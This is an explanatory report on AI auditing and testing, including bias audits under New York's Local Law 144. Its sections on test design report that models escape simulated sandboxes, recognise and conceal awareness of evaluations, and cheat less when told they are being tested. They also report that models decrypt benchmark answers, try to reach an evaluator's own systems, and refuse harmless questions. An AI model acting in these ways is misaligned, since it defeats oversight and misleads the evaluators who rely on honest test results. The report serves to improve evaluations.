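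The same objection applies to individuals, because an examiner cannot test whether someone is a good AI auditor without knowing what a good AI audit is. The government partly accepts this. It says setting up a regulated professional body now may be premature, and it wants an agreed set of skills and a code of ethics first. Its choice is still defensible because an auditor who understands statistics and discrimination law can use next year's test as well as this year's, while a certificate for this year's test may soon be worthless.

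A consortium to do this work started in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, and techUK leads its industry group. In its first year it is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that each kind of assurance work needs, and map what information auditors need from their clients. A certification scheme would come later, probably starting with auditors. NPL leads a separate Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to give assurance a stronger scientific basis, according to techUK's *One year on*.

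Professional certification would show Larkfield whether an auditor can do a careful audit, but a well-qualified auditor whose employer gives her three days for ten days' work will still miss things. A code of ethics could help her refuse such work, particularly if she could lose her certification for signing off the audit. For now, the code is planned to be voluntary and the certification does not exist.

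## Testing the AI system itself

Larkfield's certificate covers how the company manages its software. To find out how well the software performs, somebody has to run it on a set of inputs and count the errors. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. A robust system keeps working when the input is faulty, unusual or hostile. Before a laboratory can test whether a system meets this requirement, somebody has to set numerical levels for appropriate accuracy and robustness.

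### From a phrase to a test

Suppose the bank asks two laboratories whether Larkfield's CV reader is robust against hidden instructions in CVs. Each laboratory has to choose a property to test, a metric (what it will count), a data set, a pass mark and a scorer (the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure).

| Choice | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Hidden text does not change the applicant's table | Hidden text does not improve the applicant's rank |
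| Metric | Share of CVs with any changed field | Share of CVs that move up by ten places or more |
| Data set | 200 CVs with instructions copied from published attacks | 200 CVs with instructions written for this software |
| Pass mark | At most 4 failures | At most 10 failures |
| Scorer | A program that compares the two tables | A language model that judges whether the difference matters |

A competent engineer could defend every entry. The same software could pass at Laboratory A and fail at Laboratory B, even though B looks more lenient, because B's attacks may be much better. The bank would need to see all five choices to compare the two reports.

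A success rate depends on which runs are counted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can do) without setting off an alarm. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts at the weakest sandbox. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. With those included, the success rate was about 16%. The higher figure is more useful for judging what the model could do if it stopped refusing, and the lower one for judging how often it escaped in this test.

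### What the main schemes test

Under several schemes, some of these choices are fixed in advance. Singapore's AI Verify has technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, and a checklist of company processes that covers eleven principles. Larkfield could run its scoring model through the toolkit on its own computers. Larkfield would supply the test data and choose the fairness metric, but it would not need a pass mark because AI Verify does not rate systems as pass or fail. The AI Verify Foundation released a separate tool for language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024.

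In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot to test real applications, pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that general tests of a language model were a poor guide to the risks of a particular application, and that suitable test data seldom existed, so they often had to create it. They also recommended testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output. At Larkfield, this would mean checking the tables as well as the ranking. If the language model omits a nursing diploma and the scoring model then undervalues the nurse's experience, a tester who sees only her final rank cannot tell which model to fix.

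BSI's testing service is also for individual products. A test designed for one client can fit the product closely, but the bank may be unable to compare Larkfield's report with a competitor's because the two companies may have agreed different tests with BSI.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs benchmarks, which are fixed tests that anyone can use to compare models. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, contains prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. MLCommons publishes a set of practice prompts but keeps the official ones secret so that developers cannot train a model on them. A group of language models scores the answers, and the system being tested gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent".

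Most of the grades are relative. A system is "good" if it gives roughly as many unacceptable answers as a reference based on openly available models. If the reference gave unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts, a system that did the same would be "good", although a bank might find 2% far too high. Only "excellent" has a fixed limit of fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand. The company that rents Larkfield its language model could advertise such a grade, but the bank would learn almost nothing from it about how well the model reads CVs.

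COMPL-AI comes from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. It interprets the AI Act's principles as technical requirements and matches these with 27 existing benchmarks. In 2024, COMPL-AI tested twelve language models and found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. It also found that some requirements had no adequate benchmark, so developers could not measure them well. COMPL-AI gives scores between 0 and 1, but neither the Act nor the Commission has set a passing score. A high score is therefore useful evidence for Larkfield's technical file but does not give a presumption of conformity.

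### China's numerical pass marks

China has set pass marks, which Europe has not yet done. SAC/TC 260, the national committee for security standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* in October 2023. The draft called for providers to assess their services before launch and after major changes, either themselves or through a third party. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as national standard GB/T 45654 on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate content for the public, so it would not apply to Larkfield's ranking software.

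| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions scored by people, and 1,000 scored by software | At least 90% acceptable in each case |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% threshold is in the main requirements, while the thresholds for refusal are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The two refusal tests work well together because a model that refused every question would pass the first and fail the second.

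Assessors can apply these numbers more consistently than the word "withstand" in ETSI's standard, but what a pass means depends on which risks are listed. The list includes gender discrimination and privacy violations, along with incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. A high score therefore partly measures how well a service complies with Chinese political censorship.

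An overall percentage can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on gender discrimination. If an assessor picks 1,000 questions at random from a bank that just meets both minimums, about 25 will be on gender discrimination. A model could give a discriminatory answer to all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed every other question. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but 25 questions are too few to measure a failure rate accurately, so the assessor would need a much larger sample.

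### Two honest laboratories

Repeatability is the degree to which one laboratory gets the same result when it repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the degree to which different laboratories get the same result. A test may be repeatable without being reproducible, for instance if each laboratory writes its own prompts and reuses them every time.

Chance alone can make laboratories disagree. Suppose that both now adopt Laboratory A's method, with a pass mark of at most 4 failures in 200 prompts, or 2%. Each writes its own prompts of equal difficulty. The CV reader's true failure rate is 3%, so it ought to fail the test. If the failures are independent, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

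C(200, *k*) × 0.03^*k* × 0.97^(200 − *k*),

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 200. Adding up the results for *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 0.28. The software therefore passes 28% of the time, although it is worse than the limit.

The probability that one laboratory passes the system and the other fails it is 2 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 40%. Neither would have made a mistake, and if the bank saw only one report, it would have no sign that the other laboratory might have reached the opposite conclusion. Larkfield could also pay for tests at several laboratories and show the bank the first pass. With three tests, its chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%.

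A larger sample helps a great deal:

| Prompts | Failures allowed | Chance that the software passes | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 28% | 40% |
| 500 | 10 | 11% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3% | 6% |

Testing with more prompts does not help if the software's true failure rate is exactly 2%, the borderline between passing and failing. The laboratories then disagree almost half the time, whether they use 200 prompts or 1,000. A report should therefore give the number of failures and a margin of error as well as the verdict.

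The bank could instead demand strong evidence that the failure rate is below 2%. If it accepts at most a 5% risk of passing software that fails 2% of the time, it can allow no failures in a test of 200 prompts. Good software with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass only 13% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the bank could allow up to 12 failures, and the same software would pass about 79% of the time. The bank needs a longer test if it wants to protect itself from bad software and also be fair to suppliers, because a short test can do only one of these.

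Laboratories agree much more often if they use the same prompts. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent on the same 128 tasks in two sessions, with four attempts per task in each session. The agent succeeded in 103 of the 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could change the total. The standard deviation of the score between sessions was about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.75 points if all attempts had been independent.

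*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found similar stability on questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects. In five runs of the same questions, each model's highest and lowest scores differed by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The paper warns that "low variability should not be confused with correctness". When laboratories use the same prompts, the choice of prompts can't make their results differ, but it can still skew them all. If the 200 shared CVs happen to be easy, every laboratory will wrongly pass the software.

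### One right answer or sixteen

A model that usually answers a question correctly may still get it wrong on the next try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times.

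The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers used the six answers to estimate how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on the consistency measure.

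The fall would have been larger if errors were spread evenly across questions. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The top models did better because their errors were concentrated in particular questions, some of which they always got wrong. Testers can find intermittent errors by repeating a question, but they need new versions of it to find weaknesses that one wording misses.

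The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and they required 16 correct answers in a row, so the 86% does not mean that models fail one everyday task in seven. Many people would also fail to meet that requirement. Individual human volunteers were right about 91% of the time on the questions they tried from the final set.

For Larkfield, a laboratory could save each CV in four layouts, process each layout four times and count how many CVs produce 16 correct tables. The bank would want this consistency score to see whether two equally qualified nurses could get different tables because one put her education on the second page. It would also want the ordinary error rate. The software normally reads each CV once, so that rate shows how many applicants Larkfield harms.

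### Who marks the answers?

Testers often use a language model as the grader to avoid marking thousands of answers by hand. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each answer with a reference. The researchers then had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.2, review the answers that Gemini had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that Gemini rarely failed correct answers, but the review did not include answers that Gemini had accepted, so it provides no evidence about how often Gemini passed wrong ones.

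Graders do not always repeat their own judgments either. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how to measure the novelty of mathematical proofs, showed graders the same pairs of proofs three times. The language models made the same choice all three times for 9 to 11 of the 12 pairs, compared with about 3 expected from random guessing. Human graders are not necessarily more reliable. The researchers excluded one of their four human graders, who had spent a median of about seven seconds on material meant to take at least 90.

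In 2025, government AI institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Both people and a language model scored the answers. The institutes found that the automated grader's reliability varied between languages, and they also called for clearer instructions for the human scorers. A grader that works well in English might therefore miss errors involving a Malay CV from Larkfield's Singapore office.

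Some scoring decisions are matters of policy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. The researchers counted refusals as failures, so it scored 63.0% on the consistency test; it would have scored 67.4% if they had counted refusals as correct. In software that reads CVs, a refusal might be better than an invented diploma if a person then read the CV, but just as bad if the software gave the applicant a blank table and a score of 0.

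A laboratory can check its grader cheaply. It could pick at random 100 answers that the grader passed and 100 that it failed, ask two people to mark them without seeing the grader's verdicts, and publish how often both agree with the grader. The sample has to include passes, which the review of *Humanity's First Exam* left out.

### Faulty metrics

A reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), the World Privacy Forum report from which DSIT took its 38% figure, reviewed 18 tools that governments and international organisations use to govern AI. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, 38% of them included "faulty fixes", which were methods of measuring fairness or explainability that were ineffective or unsuitable outside their intended use. Some of these methods came from companies such as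 Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also develop AI systems that the tools may measure.

The 38% figure covers a small number of tools, and a tool could count as faulty because of one method among many, so it does not mean that 38% of fairness tests give the wrong answer. But IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* quotes Dixon's warning that faulty measures lead to "very poor corrections", and this could happen at Larkfield.

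Suppose an engineer finds that software scores women three points lower than men on average, and adds three points to every woman's score. The averages are now equal, so the software passes a test that compares them. But the software had been taking twenty points from women with career breaks and none from other women. The first group still loses seventeen points, and the second gains three it didn't earn. The ratio that New York's bias audits use can also miss such differences within a group. A tester who had first asked what harm the software might do would have compared women with and without career breaks.

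### The model changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version the laboratory tested, and Larkfield's supplier changes its language model several times a year. The model's name may not reveal the change. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers noticed and left the older model out of their results, but a less careful tester could have published the newer model's score under the older model's name.

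A model's settings can affect test results as much as its version. Many models have a setting for how much computing effort they use to reason before they answer. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the consistency test at high effort and 63.1% at low effort. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. If a laboratory tested Larkfield's CV reader at high effort and the company later switched to low effort to save money, the laboratory's report would be misleading even though the model was the same.

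The obvious remedy is to freeze the version and settings, record both in the report and test again whenever either changes. China's standard requires providers to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after important updates, though a provider can dispute which updates are important. Larkfield already does part of this through its supply contract and its weekly check on 500 CVs. The bank could also ask for the laboratory's test, and for a clause that invalidates the report if Larkfield switches versions without repeating that test.

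Repeated tests need some new material each time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains how papers, blog posts and shared code leak the answers to public tests onto the web, where a model with web access can find them. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. As with the quarterly tests for AIUC-1, a laboratory can combine a fixed set of CVs with a new set, and it should keep the new set secret.

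### The model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which would make the result weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 2 December, reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

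A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A tester who searched the model's answers for the word "test" would have missed most of the cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the previous version,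 Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions.

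The two findings may be compatible. The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating announced a test and also described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, a strong hint about its purpose. A model that guesses the purpose correctly can do what the tester hopes to see, but one that guesses wrongly may fail even if it would have behaved acceptably in real use. Recognising a test can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, so a laboratory cannot correct for the effect by subtracting a few points from every score.

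Models also exploit tests of ability. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether models can find obscure facts online, Anthropic found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. An evaluator who looked only at the final score could take those answers as evidence of ability. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its setup. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. AISI looks for cheating with an automated monitor and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

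Testers have several ways to make models less likely to suspect a test. AISI built a more realistic setting in which the model appears to be a coding agent working inside an AI company. AISI reports that models consider whether they are being tested much less often there than in the open-source framework it started from. It also based some test tasks on summaries of its staff's real work, to find out whether the tasks themselves or the artificial setting made models suspect a test.

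In June, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method that replays real conversations. A new model takes over from an earlier one partway through a past conversation, and the researchers count how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models suspected they were being tested about as often in these replays as in real use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

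Replays are less useful for testing rare disasters, because something that happens once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 100,000. Testers therefore still need artificial cases. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that it becomes harder to detect when a model has recognized a test as models get better at hiding this, and wants testers to have deeper access to the models. For instance, a tester who can read a model's reasoning can sometimes see that it behaved well only because it identified a possible test, provided the reasoning mentions this.

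Larkfield's scoring model cannot recognise a test, because it only turns a table into a number. The language model that reads the CVs could, particularly if the laboratory sends 200 in one afternoon, all with the same placeholder name. The laboratory could use realistic names and layouts. With the customers' agreement, it could also mix its test CVs with a normal week's applications and remove them before any recruiter sees the list. It should not tell Larkfield's engineers when the test will take place, because they could recognise a test and prepare for it much more easily than the model could.

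## What New York's mandatory bias audits show

Companies usually show test reports and certificates only to their customers, so outsiders can rarely compare how different auditors do the same job. New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use certain hiring and promotion software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. Every auditor must report the same ratio, and the results appear to be the largest public set of independent AI audits based on a single legal metric.

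New York's City Council made the audits compulsory, and DCWP set the calculation by rule, so no committee of national bodies had to agree on it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkfield chooses its own measures and limits and can keep the results private. New York City chooses the measure and requires the employer to post a summary of the results, but it sets no limit for them to meet, and no accreditation body checks the auditors.

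The employer is responsible for complying, not the company that sells the software. If a New York hospital ranks applicants with Larkfield's product, the hospital must obtain the audit, post the summary and tell applicants about the software. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

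### From selection rate to impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group that advances to the next stage. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

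US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method puts one group at a disadvantage. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. The hospital could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other laws.

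Now suppose that 20 more people applied without stating their sex. The auditor has to report that there were 20 of them, but leaves them out of the calculation. The true ratio depends on who they were and what happened to them:

| The 20 other applicants | Women's rate | Men's rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 40/100 = 0.40 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 women, all rejected | 40/120 = 0.33 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
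| 10 women and 10 men, all rejected | 40/110 = 0.36 | 50/110 = 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 20 women, all advanced | 60/120 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 1.00 |

If *s* of the *n* known members of a group advanced and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For the women, the range is 0.33 to 0.50. The auditor could narrow it by reporting how many of the 20 applicants of unknown group advanced, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, but the law does not require this.

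### The 116 published audits

The city keeps no public register of the audits. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for them on careers pages, in privacy policies, on auditors' websites and through search engines. Finding one audit on an auditor's site often led them to others. Some employers overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, so the researchers began to save permanent copies. They had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could verify the data they had taken from it.

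By early November 2024 the researchers had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. A single report can cover several tools or jobs, and these contained 116 audits by 11 auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

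A fair tool can produce a ratio below 0.8 by chance, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. An audit contains many ratios, some of them for very small groups. Suppose a fair tool advances half of all applicants, and one group has only ten applicants. The group's ratio falls below 0.8 if three or fewer of them advance, which happens about 17% of the time. An audit with several groups of that size is quite likely to include at least one ratio below 0.8.

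Missing data could also hide low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be in the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% could be if the unknown applicants were distributed among the groups like the known ones.

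The calculation shows that a published ratio above 0.8 is often too uncertain to rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, but neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools violate it. Both are based on the lowest possible selection rate, as if the software had rejected every unknown applicant it could have. The researchers also held the other groups' rates constant, which makes the range wider. In the table above, the ratio stays at 0.80 if the unknown applicants are half men and half women and the software rejects them all.

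### Invented and pooled data

Auditors are supposed to use historical data, meaning records of how the software treated real applicants. If there is too little for a statistically significant audit, they may use test data instead. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the type in the remaining 9%.

Some of the test data was useless for measuring bias. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same chance of a high score, so the ratios will be close to 1 for large groups however biased the software is. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

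An auditor using historical data may pool records from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Employers also choose different cut-off scores, so the same software can have a high impact ratio at one employer and a low one at another.

Pooling can make two opposite biases cancel out. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes the economist Sarah Bana's example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each kind of job. The software advances 30 men and 50 women for the warehouse, and 50 men and 30 women for finance. In the pooled data, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1. For each job separately, the ratio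 for the less favoured sex is 0.6.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind in about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that had all used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

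The data runs from 2018 to 2022 and comes from software that scores people on online games, so the percentages may not apply to a product that reads CVs. About 60% of the applicants had not stated their race. But the study is good evidence that a pooled ratio can look fine while many individual positions have a problem. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately, and point out that the city appears to merge data from different employers and positions in its own example calculation.

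### What the metric cannot detect

Even with complete data from a single employer, the impact ratio would miss some of the harm that Larkfield's software could do. Suppose 50 of 100 men advance. Among 100 women, all ten with a career break are rejected, and 45 of the other 90 advance. The women's selection rate is 0.45 and the men's is 0.5, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9, well above four-fifths. The law also does not require auditors to compare applicants by age, disability or pregnancy.

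The calculation also changes if the software only gives scores. Auditors then report the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. This does not match how recruiters use Larkfield's list. If 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1. But the top 20 could still be 15 men and 5 women, and a recruiter who stopped there would consider men at three times the rate of women.

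These are failures of validity, and doing the required calculation more carefully would not fix them. An auditor could add other comparisons, such as one for the top twenty, but the employer does not have to pay for them.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, make a similar complaint from the auditors' side. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits. They call the impact ratio "both limited and misleading" when it is the only test of fairness, because equal rates do not show that the software judged anyone's qualifications correctly. They also object that nobody has to act when an audit finds a ratio below 0.8.

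### What the auditors did

The impact ratio compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1.

Some auditors had a sensible reason not to use the group with the highest selection rate as the benchmark. Suppose that 50 of 100 white applicants to the hospital advance, along with 40 of 100 Black applicants and both of the only two Native Hawaiian applicants. If the Native Hawaiian selection rate of 1.0 is the benchmark, the ratio is 0.5 for white applicants and 0.4 for Black applicants. An auditor might prefer not to judge 200 people against two, and use the white applicants as the benchmark instead, which gives the Native Hawaiian applicants a ratio of 2. In one published audit, the auditor seems to have chosen the benchmark only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. Most of the other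 cases were DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, where DCI's way of combining data sometimes led to a different benchmark. Two auditors could therefore publish different ratios from the same records.

The law also allows auditors to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often leave out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish this exception because it removes some of the people the law is meant to protect. It does remove them, but without the exception, groups of five or ten people would produce many false alarms. A better rule might be to publish the number of applicants in each small group and the number who advanced, with a margin of error.

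Other faults are harder to defend. Some reports gave selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table, although rounding could explain part of this. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor must have set its own. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

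The auditors reply that the law asks for too little and that they depend on what clients give them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the law does not specify where the data should come from or how old it may be, and they suspect from the population figures that some audits used data from outside New York. They suggest requiring data from the past 12 months and from hiring in the city. They also want regulators to choose a small share of audited systems at random and run the software themselves to verify the client's data, which would deter both dishonest clients and careless auditors. But even with these gaps in the law, nobody had to use random numbers as scores or declare that a tool had passed when most of the demographic data was missing. Being paid by the client may have influenced these decisions.

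### Why silence does not prove a breach

Most employers published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers, ending up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

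The other 95% may or may not have been breaking the law, because an employer's silence has at least seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such software, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its software, may still be looking for an auditor, may be withholding a bad result, may notify applicants by email or post, or may have put the documents where nobody could find them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

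The third explanation is especially important because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The law applies only if the software replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. Under the city's rule, it does so if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two hospitals could use the same version of Larkfield's software, and only the one that gave the score the most weight would need an audit. The other could say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, even if they never look past the twentieth name. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

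*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it did not use such tools for jobs in New York.

Others probably withheld bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because one violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500 in fines, whereas a posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes amendments that increase this risk, under which an employer could be liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless it can show that the tool is job-related and necessary, and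 that no less discriminatory practice would do.

The published audits are therefore not a random sample, and the tools in them may be fairer than tools without a published audit. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The 53% in the later study is not directly comparable because it is the share of audits with at least one ratio below 0.8, so an audit with one low ratio out of 30 is included in that share. The later study also covered many more reports.

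### One problem or seventeen

DCWP could have demanded the documents that outsiders could not find. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. (Both write for DCI, which sells these audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement.) Even if the hotline worked perfectly, applicants who do not know that software ranked them would rarely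 complain.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP had made its decisions without using its formal workbook for such reviews or seeking the help available from the city's technology office.

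DCWP found one violation in the same documents where the Comptroller found 17 potential ones, a striking disagreement between two public bodies. It does not prove that DCWP missed 16 violations, because nobody has fully investigated the Comptroller's findings. The 32 companies had all published something, so even a better review of their audits would not have found an employer that had hidden a bad result.

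DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak, since a department that rarely looks for violations will have little evidence of them. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

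### Changes in 2026

The department now has a more aggressive leader, Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new division for research and analytics, so the argument about limited resources is less convincing than it was in 2025. Algorithmic decisions are one of Levine's early priorities, but they compete for attention with hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised pricing. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks.

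New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (Local Law 25 of 2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The researchers will learn much more if they can get records from employers that have never posted an audit.

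## Whether an auditor paid by its client can be independent

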